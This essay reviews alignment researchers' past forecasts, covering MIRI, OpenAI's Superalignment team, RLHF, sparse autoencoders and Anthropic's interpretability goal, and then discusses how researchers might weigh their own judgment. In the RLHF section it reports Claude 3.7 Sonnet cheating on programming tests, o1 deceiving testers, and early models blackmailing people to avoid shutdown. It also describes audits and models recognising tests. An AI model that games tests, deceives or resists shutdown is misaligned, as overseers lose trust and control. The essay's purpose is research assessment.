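Alignment researchers have written down few forecasts with dates and even fewer with probabilities. Their record is a handful of cases, and nobody can calculate a success rate from it. The cases are also unrepresentative, because they come from organisations that announced a bet publicly or explained why they had given one up. Agendas that researchers quietly dropped are missing from the record.

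### MIRI's annual predictions

The closest thing to a scored record comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment long before the large AI companies did. For each year from 2015 to 2017, its director, Nate Soares, predicted how much progress MIRI would make in several areas of theory, from 1 for limited progress to 5 for sizable progress. Soares and his colleague Scott Garrabrant rated the results on the same scale. The next table, from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), gives each prediction followed by its rating.

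| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty (probabilities for unproved mathematical facts) and naturalised induction (learning about a world that contains the learner) | 3, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 2, then 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning reliably about a more powerful system) | 3, then 3 | 1, then 4 | 1, then 4 |
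| Error tolerance | 3, then 1 | 3, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| Value specification | 1, then 1 | 3, then 2 | 1, then 1 |

Soares got eight of the 15 predictions exactly right and missed by two or more points on five. His average error was 0.93 points, a little better than the 1.13 he would have got by saying 3 every time. But for 2016 and 2017, his average error was 1.0 points, and repeating the previous year's rating would have reduced it to 0.7.

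Fifteen predictions are too few to settle much, and the people who made them also graded them. MIRI points out that the forecasts look better in a coarser version of the table. Six of the nine predictions in that version are exactly right, but it merges most of the last three areas into one, so the surprising progress on Vingean reflection in 2016 hides the disappointments in the other two. The ratings also left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, and its largest bet was mostly secret.

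### A new foundation for AI

*2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that MIRI's senior staff had come to see an early arrival of human-level AI as more likely than they had thought before. That year MIRI bet on several new lines of research, which its *2018 Update* (2018) describes only in outline. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the process of repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Almost all modern AI relies on gradient descent, and MIRI thought that a human-level system built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice.

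In November 2018, MIRI wrote that none of the researchers expected the work to stall soon, and that some hoped it might eventually provide a way to tackle every basic alignment problem. MIRI gave no probability or deadline. It thought the research might be unusually tractable for its staff because they had solved similar conceptual problems before and shared a taste for foundational questions. They were also encouraged that each line of inquiry kept leading to exciting new ones. But MIRI acknowledged that the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

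Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they expected human-level AI.

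The expectation that the research would not die soon was therefore wrong, or nearly wrong, given that a few staff stayed on to try to rescue it. The broader hope is harder for outsiders to judge, because MIRI kept the technical details private. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, the problem may have been as tractable as the researchers thought. The case suggests that a steady supply of exciting new questions is weak evidence that a solution is getting closer. A year before giving up, MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress", although it was disappointed with the concrete results.

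After MIRI gave up on its own approach, Soares and his colleagues remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

### Superintelligence in four years

OpenAI set a much clearer deadline in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would aim to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Its standard for success included giving machine-learning and safety researchers enough evidence to convince them that the problem was solved.

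The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align more powerful systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the plan was "pretty likely" to work. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he called alignment "very tractable". He said the team should know how to make an automated researcher trustworthy by mid-2025, leaving mostly engineering, and should have almost finished building it by mid-2026, provided AI models were capable enough by then.

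*OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* welcomed the money and attention but expressed doubt that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it was promised. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips, and one said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that the company needed to raise its safety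 work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

Leike's first failed forecast was about his employer. In 2023 he was "pretty confident" that the team could get a lot more computing power if it had a good plan for using it. He told 80,000 Hours that if all that remained was to ask for more chips, the problem would be mostly solved.

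The four-year goal, like the fusion planners' 1998 date for a demonstration reactor, depended on resources that never came. If July 2027 passes without a solution, the missing computing power will be only a partial excuse, because other companies have worked on the same problem with growing budgets.

Leike's technical forecast can still be partly checked, because he moved to Anthropic and continued to work on automating alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and could run standard experiments mostly by itself. He thought a human-level automated researcher was in sight, close to the schedule he gave in 2023. But his team had made little progress on hard tasks that have no clear right answer, despite focusing on them for much of 2025, and alignment research is such a task. He still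 considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

In a June 2026 interview summarised by Reed, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought that AI companies' alignment plans might work but saw no compelling evidence that they would survive the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Seven months before the deadline, nobody has met OpenAI's own standard of convincing the field.

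### Training that worked better than feared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has exceeded its critics' expectations more than any other method. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained on their preferences. The Superalignment team thought RLHF would need replacing, and Leike argued in 2023 that it would stop working once AI did things that people could not evaluate. But it worked well enough on the models of the time to help make ChatGPT hugely popular. Leike told AXRP that improving OpenAI's models in this way had grown from part of one team's work into a project for more than a hundred people.

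A later forecast by Leike shows that training can work better than an expert fears. Companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived its testers, and most of these early models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic, but he now says the memo "didn't age well".

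Anthropic dealt with the blackmail and similar behaviour by adding some training examples, practice prompts and artificial data about which answers to reward. Leike reports that the behaviour fell to essentially zero in the company's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He also found Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more aligned overall than the two Claude 4 models released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 more aligned still. He judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be about as aligned as Opus 4.5. The main measure is an automated audit, in which researchers give one AI model a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. The auditing model then tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and a third model judges what happened.

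Leike calls this measure the best available but very imperfect. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. His team found that one set of training data made Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, and removed that data. The model then noticed tests less often and also behaved better, which suggests that it was not behaving well mainly because it recognised tests. Anthropic was judging its own products, but Leike had written that he expected the opposite, so he was not just confirming a long-held belief.

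*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concludes that more capable models have also been more aligned by several measures, but that alignment has not improved fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as progress on the real problem. In a discussion of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, one reader argued that pessimists before 2020 expected advanced AI to be a ruthless optimiser, and that today's models behave much more like people. On this view, the pessimists' failed prediction is a reason to trust the rest of their theory less.

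The pessimists can answer that their main forecast was about AI much smarter than people. Leike agrees that alignment is still "on easy mode", because researchers can read and understand what the models do. His forecast that RLHF will break down on superhuman tasks hasn't been fully tested either. I count the results as real progress on aligning existing models, and I think anyone who expected training to fail at this level of ability was wrong. MIRI's 2018 claim that human-level systems built on today's principles would be too opaque to align remains open, since good behaviour in tests doesn't make a model less opaque.

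A reader of Leike's essay also objected to the plan to hand alignment research over to AI. Human scientists catch one another's mistakes because different groups make different ones, but thousands of copies of one model, or of closely related models, may all make the same mistake. Averaging people's forecasts can likewise fail when the forecasters make the same mistake.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model instead of judging it by its behaviour. Their main difficulty is that a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. If it works, each feature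 stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company used the method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, making a version of Claude that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

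Google DeepMind's interpretability team also invested in sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, it listed making them work on larger models as one of its two main goals. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) called them an effective way to find interpretable features. Neither the update nor the paper's summary put a probability on the larger hope that the method would make models easy to understand.

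In 2025 seven of that paper's eight authors helped write a much less hopeful report. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some practical task easier. The team chose recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on a different set that included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety rules).

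The simple method, a linear probe that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, did best and was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on a single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A detector that combined about 20 features could fit them, but it still did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

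Two of the same researchers also worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which had similar results. Simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising at first. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked" several times by good results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with, and say they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win. Earlier successes may have had the same weakness. Kantamneni and Engels point out that each came from a close study of a single example, and that some made less rigorous comparisons than others.

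Smith and colleagues were not sure why the method had failed. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder was working as intended, or the autoencoder may have missed a concept that was there. They said it was extremely hard to distinguish a fundamental problem from one that researchers could fix. They stopped giving priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though the features had helped them spot flaws in their own data, such as formatting differences that gave away which prompts were harmful.

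People who continue with the method reasonably reply that a dictionary of features could be more useful for finding problems nobody has thought of. Researchers can train a probe to find harmful intent because they already know to look for it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Smith and colleagues also considered this kind of investigation promising. The two groups mostly agree about the evidence but disagree about how much more effort the method deserves.

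This agenda got useful feedback much faster than MIRI's. The researchers could compare their method with an alternative that needed few resources, on a task that had right answers. Their method was weaker than they had hoped, though the task was only a stand-in for the larger goal. Within about a year of the optimistic paper, they had changed their priorities.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Amodei drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same period. In April 2025 he wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way, like an MRI scan, to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. That forecast comes due between 2030 and 2035.

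Amodei based his optimism on recent work that traced the circuits behind the steps in a model's reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, Claude first activates a feature for Texas and then combines it with the idea of a capital to reach Austin. Researchers had found only a small number of these circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. He worried that AI might become extremely powerful as early as 2026 or 2027, before anyone could interpret it properly.

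By late 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability much more. In an October update to its safety roadmap, it reported that these methods had become an important part of its alignment assessments and contributed evidence to all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Leike's team also used them to estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. These are advances since 2023, when Leike told AXRP that interpretability had produced no "slam dunk" results on language models.

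However, Anthropic has not shown that interpretability reliably detects most problems. According to Leike, the best overall measure of alignment was still the automated audit, which looks at what models do. The October update does not mention the 2027 goal, but it retires a broader alignment goal that Anthropic had set for 1 October 2026, while the company reconsiders which goals work best. Anthropic says it completed some of the several kinds of work that the broader goal covered, but tested its arguments for its models' safety less extensively than it had intended. Retiring that goal is therefore not evidence that the interpretability goal has failed.

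The 2027 goal will be difficult to score. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Checking whether a method detects most problems also requires a complete list of them, including those nobody has found. Researchers can partly test this by planting known flaws in models and counting how many a team finds using only interpretability tools. A success rate of 90% would be impressive, but planted flaws might be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

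### What specialists and funders expect

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. All but one of the specialists rated at least one area as both important and tractable.

That result is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. Someone who rated 20 areas and had a 15% chance of approving of each would approve of at least one 96% of the time. Two specialists could also both be optimistic, but about entirely different areas. The ratings are too recent to compare with results, and scoring them fairly will require someone to specify what would count as progress in each area.

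Specialists have disagreed widely about which work is promising. In the spring of 2025, Smith and colleagues were moving away from a leading interpretability method because they thought the field had put too much into it. At about the same time, Amodei was urging companies, academics and neuroscientists to put more into interpretability overall. Leike had called alignment "very tractable" less than three years after MIRI's leaders dismissed most of the existing approaches. They all knew the field well and had access to much of the same published evidence, so at least some of them must have been badly wrong about what was tractable.

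Funders have kept better records. Open Philanthropy asks its staff to make probabilistic predictions about their grants. In a 2022 review, Javier Prieto examined 743 predictions that had come due. The staff were reasonably well calibrated overall but overconfident when they gave a probability of 90% or more. Their Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Prieto attributed the better score mainly to good calibration and saw more room for improvement in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

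The record is a limited guide to alignment agendas. It covers all of the foundation's causes, from global health to AI, and about half of the predictions were about events no more than two years away. Staff usually scored their own predictions. Many predictions were about whether a grantee would reach a particular milestone, which is much easier to judge than whether a line of research will solve its central problem.

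In 2017, the person who led Open Philanthropy's AI safety work assessed MIRI's theoretical research, which preceded its secret programme. He gave it about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and other alignment research went ahead too. He thought other research, especially on teaching AI to reason from human examples and feedback, was about 75% likely to be more promising. Training on human feedback has since become standard, which supports his view that other research was more promising. His 10% estimate can't be scored because MIRI's theory never reached maturity.

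## How much weight should alignment researchers give their own judgment?

Alignment researchers have to choose agendas without knowing how often such choices succeed, and people they respect will often disagree with them. Some think researchers should follow their own view anyway, because pursuing a new direction takes conviction and outsiders can't judge it. Others would defer to base rates and the average opinion of informed people. A third group would spread effort across many agendas and use the results to choose among them.

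### Following your own view

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), the alignment researcher tsvibt advises people who want to solve the hardest parts of alignment to defer to others as little as possible. Everyone starts out deferring on many questions, but researchers can spend years working from a borrowed assumption before anyone examines it. The most important problems also tend to be illegible, meaning it is hard to show others why they matter or what progress on them would look like. Illegible problems attract less funding and fewer mentors, so a researcher who waits for approval may never start. tsvibt also wants newcomers to be critical of their own ideas, and to spend five or ten times as much effort as they otherwise would on inventing proposals and then working out why they must fail.

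Some people similarly argue that if a new direction in any field of science were obviously promising, somebody would already have taken it. In an online debate among researchers, a critic replied that work that baffles the public can still make sense to other specialists. He guessed that people who work on an approach usually have less than one bit of information about its prospects that other experts in the field lack, unless they have already run the crucial experiment. One bit doubles the odds, which would raise a 10% chance to 18%. His opponent thought the most successful researchers have many bits and can explain in detail why rival approaches won't work. Three bits would raise a 10% chance to 47%.

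Neither had data. The critic wondered whether anyone had checked if Nobel laureates' work looked promising beforehand, but that check would include only successes, which look obvious in hindsight. The clinical trial forecasts are better evidence that insiders know something, since investigators seemed better at judging their own trials than outside experts are at judging cancer treatments. But the critic suspected that unsuccessful researchers are almost as confident as successful ones, in which case confidence alone is weak evidence that a researcher will succeed.

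### Deferring to other people and to base rates

Lewis takes nearly the opposite view in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that on almost any question, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person.

For example, Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei were already arguing in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI, about whether a model trained to behave well would keep behaving well as it grew more powerful. Amodei expected it would, but Irving thought something might change abruptly once models became smarter than people, because no training data comes from that level of ability. Suppose one of them gives continued good behaviour an 80% chance and the other 40%. An outsider who considers them equally good judges has no reason to favour either and would say 60%. Lewis argues that Irving and Amodei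 are in the same position as the outsider, so they should also say 60%. Each person's probability already reflects the evidence they find convincing, so anyone who averages the two and then moves back towards their own view counts their own evidence twice.

Lewis accepts that mavericks are sometimes right. He thinks the best of them resemble venture capitalists, whose bold guesses come true more often than they would by chance but less than half the time.

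Others defer to a base rate instead of to people. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) was sceptical of heuristic arguments, a mathematical approach to understanding neural networks, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and rough intuition. He expected the same of alignment. This is a sensible starting point, but the base rate depends on which cases count as similar. Progress in making models more capable may be a poor guide to progress in making them safe, and AI systems that can prove theorems have made mathematical agendas easier to pursue than they were in 2023.

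Choosing whom to defer to is just as hard. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Someone asking about an alignment agenda could consult machine-learning researchers, alignment researchers or the few people who work on that agenda, and might get three different answers. The people who know an agenda best chose to work on it, so they are likely to think well of it.

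Deference can also harm a group even when it helps each member. One reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, with each person partly copying the average of the earlier guesses. The more they copied, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If every researcher deferred, nobody would look for evidence that might prove the consensus wrong.

Lewis's solution is to keep two probabilities. The one "by my lights" comes only from a person's own reading of the evidence, while the one all things considered also takes other people's views into account. A researcher might put an agenda's chances at 50% by their own lights and 15% all things considered, and work on it anyway because somebody should. The first number is the one to tell colleagues, since it gives them independent evidence to average. Lewis admits that many people may not be able to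 spend a career on an idea they expect to fail, and that groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident.

Many researchers rely partly on their own judgment and partly on other people's. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recalls in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that he took up interpretability without being sure it was the best option. After some time in the field, he still deferred to colleagues about parts of the case for it, and he didn't think this held him back much. In a later post, he wrote that people "often wildly overrate inside views", although he thinks they are worth developing.

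### Spreading effort and letting results decide

Irving himself backs many agendas at once "because we don't know what will work", and he doubts that the big AI companies know either. Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded in 2026, calls its plan a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". Its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They also believe that safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely experimental. Resolution's agendas include the theory of how neural networks learn, ways for AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, and game theory. The founders expect a partial success in one to fill gaps in another.

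Funders have backed the idea. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant from the foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside researchers. The institute says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

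A portfolio still requires judgment, because somebody has to decide what goes into it and when to drop something. It is unclear how results will affect those decisions. Of Resolution's $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs, neither of which shows whether any of its agendas is working.

### How far to shrink an estimate

Shrinkage turns a compromise between the first two positions into a number. Let q be the researcher's own probability that an agenda will succeed, b the base rate, and w the weight on the researcher's view, from 0 to 1. The combined probability, p, is given by:

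ln[p/(1 − p)] = w × ln[q/(1 − q)] + (1 − w) × ln[b/(1 − b)]

Each term is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Averaging log-odds instead of percentages correctly treats a move from 1% to 2% as a large change.

Suppose the base rate is 10%, the researcher says 50%, and w is 0.3. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so the researcher's term is zero. The base rate's log-odds are ln(1/9), or −2.20, and 0.7 times that is −1.54. This converts to odds of about 0.21 to 1, or a probability of 18%. These odds are nearly double the base rate's, so using this weight amounts to crediting the researcher with just under one bit of extra knowledge, about what the critic in the online debate would allow.

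The next table gives the result for other estimates and weights, with the same 10% base rate.

| Researcher's own estimate | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 | Weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| 90% | 15% | 29% | 50% |
| 99% | 18% | 46% | 77% |

At a weight of 0.3, even someone who is 99% sure ends up below even odds.

The base rate matters as much as the weight. If a researcher gives a weight of 0.3 to their own estimate of 50%, a base rate of 5% produces a forecast of 11%, and a base rate of 20% produces 27%. Nobody knows the base rate for alignment agendas, so 10% is only an illustration.

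Ideally, researchers would base the weight on their own track record. Someone with 100 resolved forecasts could find the value of w that would have made them most accurate. Few alignment researchers have nearly that many, so they have to borrow a weight from people in similar situations. The evidence from grant reviewers, investigators and AI researchers suggests a weight above zero but well below one. It should be lower for distant dates than for next year's experiment, where the researcher has had more practice and quicker feedback. A researcher whose 50% already accounts for the base rate should not move it toward the base rate again, because that would count the base rate twice.

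### What weak judgment is worth

A researcher whose probabilities need this much correction can still be useful for choosing between agendas. Suppose someone rates ten agendas, and the correlation between the ratings and how the agendas turn out is r. If both follow bell curves (strictly, if they are jointly normal), the highest of ten ratings is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Only a fraction r of that advantage carries over to the outcome:

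Expected gain from choosing the top-rated agenda = 1.54 × r

With r at 0.3, the gain is 0.46 standard deviations, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 68th. (This 0.3 is a correlation and need not equal the weight in the shrinkage formula.) The top-rated agenda would also have about a 20% chance of being the best of the ten, compared with 10% for one picked at random, even though ratings this weak explain only 9% of the variation in outcomes.

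Research payoffs probably don't follow a bell curve, because a few agendas may be worth far more than all the rest. One way to model this is to assume that the logarithm of an agenda's value follows a bell curve. If each standard deviation multiplies the value by about seven and r is 0.3, choosing the top-rated of ten agendas yields 2.2 times as much on average as choosing at random. Yet the chosen agenda would still be worth less than the average one about 70% of the time, because rare successes pull the average up. A skilled researcher could therefore go a whole career without a success that shows their skill.

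This model assumes that ratings predict breakthroughs as well as they predict ordinary progress. If they don't, judgment is worth much less. Suppose one agenda in 100 is a breakthrough worth 1,000 points, and the others differ by about a point. A random choice gets ten points on average from the chance of a breakthrough. Using ratings that sort only the ordinary agendas adds about half a point, while using ratings that raise the chance of picking a breakthrough from 1% to 2% adds ten. Grant reviewers' scores predict citations slightly, but we can't tell from that whether they predict breakthroughs or only sort ordinary work.

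Shared errors limit what a funder can gain by asking more people. If k people each have a correlation of r with the outcome, and any two of them have a correlation of c with each other, then the correlation of their average rating with the outcome is:

R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

Suppose that ten people's ratings each correlate 0.3 with the truth (r). If the people have nothing in common except what they know about the truth, their ratings correlate 0.09 with each other (c) and their average rating correlates 0.71 with the truth (R). Choosing the agenda they rate highest then gains 1.09 standard deviations. If they share mentors, friends and reading, c might be 0.6, which would lower R to 0.38 and the gain to 0.58, not much better than the 0.46 from asking one person. Asking a thousand such people would barely help, since R could never exceed 0.39. Alignment is a small field in which many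 people have read the same arguments, so a funder would learn more from a few competent outsiders than from another ten insiders.

### Choosing a project

A researcher deciding what to work on needs to know which option is best, not whether it will probably succeed. An agenda with an 18% chance of success may be an excellent choice if the alternatives are crowded or less important. The researcher's own understanding also affects the outcome, which is a good reason to follow their own inside view even when someone else's is more accurate.

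Suppose a senior colleague thinks success on agenda A would be three times as valuable as success on agenda B, and a newcomer believes them. The newcomer doesn't really understand why A matters, so they have a 2% chance of useful progress on it, compared with 20% on B, which they understand well. If success on B is worth one unit, the expected value of working on A is 0.06 and that of working on B is 0.2. The newcomer should choose B even though they believe the colleague about A. The answer changes if the colleague can supervise the work, because the newcomer can then rely on the colleague's understanding as well as their conclusion.

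A wrong choice also does fairly little harm if the researcher can change course. Nanda thought he could have left interpretability within a few months without hard feelings.

Researchers may still overrate how much their agenda needs them. Irving thinks safety researchers at AI companies tend to see themselves as a "special snowflake", the only person pursuing an important line of work. He advises them to think of themselves in more general terms and ask what someone with their general knowledge could do elsewhere, since the company would probably cover some of their work if they left. He concludes that many of them should join governments. That conclusion partly reflects his own career, but the exercise is useful for anyone too absorbed in the details of their own project.

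### Funding a portfolio

A funder can act on weak judgment more safely than an individual because it can fund several agendas and doesn't need its first choice to be the best. If r is 0.3, funding the three top-rated agendas out of ten gives just under a 50% chance of including the best one, compared with 20% for funding only the top-rated one. The average quality of the funded agendas falls from 0.46 standard deviations above the mean to 0.32. Funding three is usually still the better choice when one success could be worth more than everything else combined, unless it spreads the money too thinly to test any agenda properly.

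The agendas also need to be able to fail for different reasons. Ten independent agendas with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Suppose instead that they all depend on one assumption that has an even chance of being true, and that each has a 20% chance of succeeding if it is true. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45%. Resolution's agendas share such an assumption. Irving is betting heavily that AI can speed up the research, especially the theory, because a computer can check a proof. If AI is bad at the parts of alignment research that nobody can check, several agendas will slow down together. Resolution's founders say they aren't confident automation will work in time.

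Funders should be wary of backing only the proposals that most reviewers like. A proposal with one well-informed supporter and several doubters may add more to a portfolio than a fourth version of the most popular idea, even if it is less likely to succeed.

### Relying on success by a date

An AI company that plans to train a much more powerful model once its alignment methods are ready has to make a much harder forecast. It needs to estimate how likely the methods are to succeed, because ranking them correctly won't help if they all fail. It also needs to estimate when they will be ready, and researchers in almost every field have been worst at predicting dates.

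Suppose the company's researchers are 90% sure that their agenda will work. With a base rate of 10% and a weight of 0.3 on their judgment, that becomes 29%. If a successful agenda has a 50% chance of being ready on time, the company has about a 15% chance of having a working method when it needs one. These inputs are illustrative, but corrections no larger than some that the clinical investigators needed can turn a plan that seemed likely to succeed into one that will probably fail.

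The consequences of a mistake also differ. A researcher whose agenda fails loses some years of work, and a funder loses a grant. A company that trains a system it can't control may have no chance to try again, and other people would bear much of the harm.

Success on today's models is only partial evidence about later ones. Around 2022, Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poems, it readily wrote racist ones. Tom Reed, who was interviewing Irving, suggested that more capable models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but didn't think anyone should count on it, and mentioned that a recent Claude model had mistaken his question about a rental contract for a cyberattack.

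Companies also have a motive to believe the forecast that suits them. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a chief executive who consults two thinkers. One believes that alignment is too hard to be compatible with a race to build AI, and the other has a view that could just about justify racing. The executive adopts the second view as the company's official position. This is a caricature and not evidence about any real company, but it shows how a company could settle on a convenient forecast without anyone being dishonest, because the person choosing between the experts has a stake in the answer.

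A company can rely less on forecasts by taking the next step only after a method has worked, rather than because its researchers expect one to work by then. This requires extra time in the schedule. Irving thinks the methods that turn out to be safe may be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't, which a company in a close race could hardly accept. The risk that a less careful rival will get there first could be a reason to go ahead despite a low chance of success, but it doesn't raise that chance.

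### Making judgment testable

Researchers can find out how much weight their judgment deserves only if they record judgments that could turn out to be wrong. The simplest way is to write down dated predictions with probabilities, such as "There is a 60% chance that this method will beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts by June", rather than "This direction is promising." Questions that resolve within months are best, because a researcher needs dozens of them to measure their calibration. A researcher who can't predict the results of their own next experiment has little reason to trust their ten-year view, though good short-term forecasts don't guarantee good long-term ones, as the Persuasion Tournament showed.

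Intermediate results help researchers judge an agenda only if a failing agenda would probably miss them. Suppose an agenda has an 18% chance of success, and would reach a certain milestone within a year 70% of the time if it were going to succeed and 20% of the time if it weren't. Reaching the milestone raises its chance of success to 43%, and missing it lowers the chance to 8%. If the milestone were easier, so that a successful agenda would reach it 90% of the time and a failing one 80%, reaching it would raise the chance only to 20%. MIRI's steady supply of exciting new questions was an easy milestone of this kind.

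The Alignment Project pays researchers monthly in arrears, and UK AISI makes the payments conditional on reports about milestones. This keeps funders informed, but it could also encourage applicants to propose milestones they are sure to meet. A funder should therefore ask how likely a failing project would be to meet the same milestones.

A stopping rule states in advance what would make a researcher give up or change direction. Without one, the researcher can easily explain away each disappointment separately. The rule needn't be automatic, since ARPA-E's directors saw many struggling projects recover, but a researcher who overrides it should have to say what they have learned since writing it. It also helps if researchers can stop without ending their careers. A job advertisement in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* includes sustaining "a culture of celebrating negative research results"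 among the duties of Resolution's new head of operations. Resolution also counts evidence that alignment is hard among the results its grant is meant to produce.

A team can check its forecasting process by asking people with no stake in the agenda for their probabilities before it shares its own, so that the answers are independent. Lewis suggests a similar test for researchers who think they know something the experts have missed, which is to publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. A researcher could first predict how far opinion will move. If they expect a large shift and get a small one, they have probably overrated the argument. Lewis finds it suspiciously self-serving to conclude instead that the experts are too biased to understand it.

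### Does testing favour measurable work?

Wentworth's essay contains a serious objection to all of this. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it really knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI models argue opposing sides of a question for a judge. He produces some toy results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. When this happens across a field, most of the people left are working on whatever produces visible results, whether or not it matters. Milestones and dated predictions could make this worse, because Bob will always have more to report than Alice. tsvibt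 similarly warns that people who discuss only neat, empirical or mathematical questions will miss the hard parts of alignment.

A reader who reviewed the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". If nobody can make progress on a problem yet, it makes sense to work on one where progress is possible. Wentworth allows that the easy problems might be the right ones, but he objects that the selection would favour them either way, so their popularity is no evidence that they are the right ones. To settle the matter for a particular agenda, someone would have to show how its measurable results bear on the larger problem.

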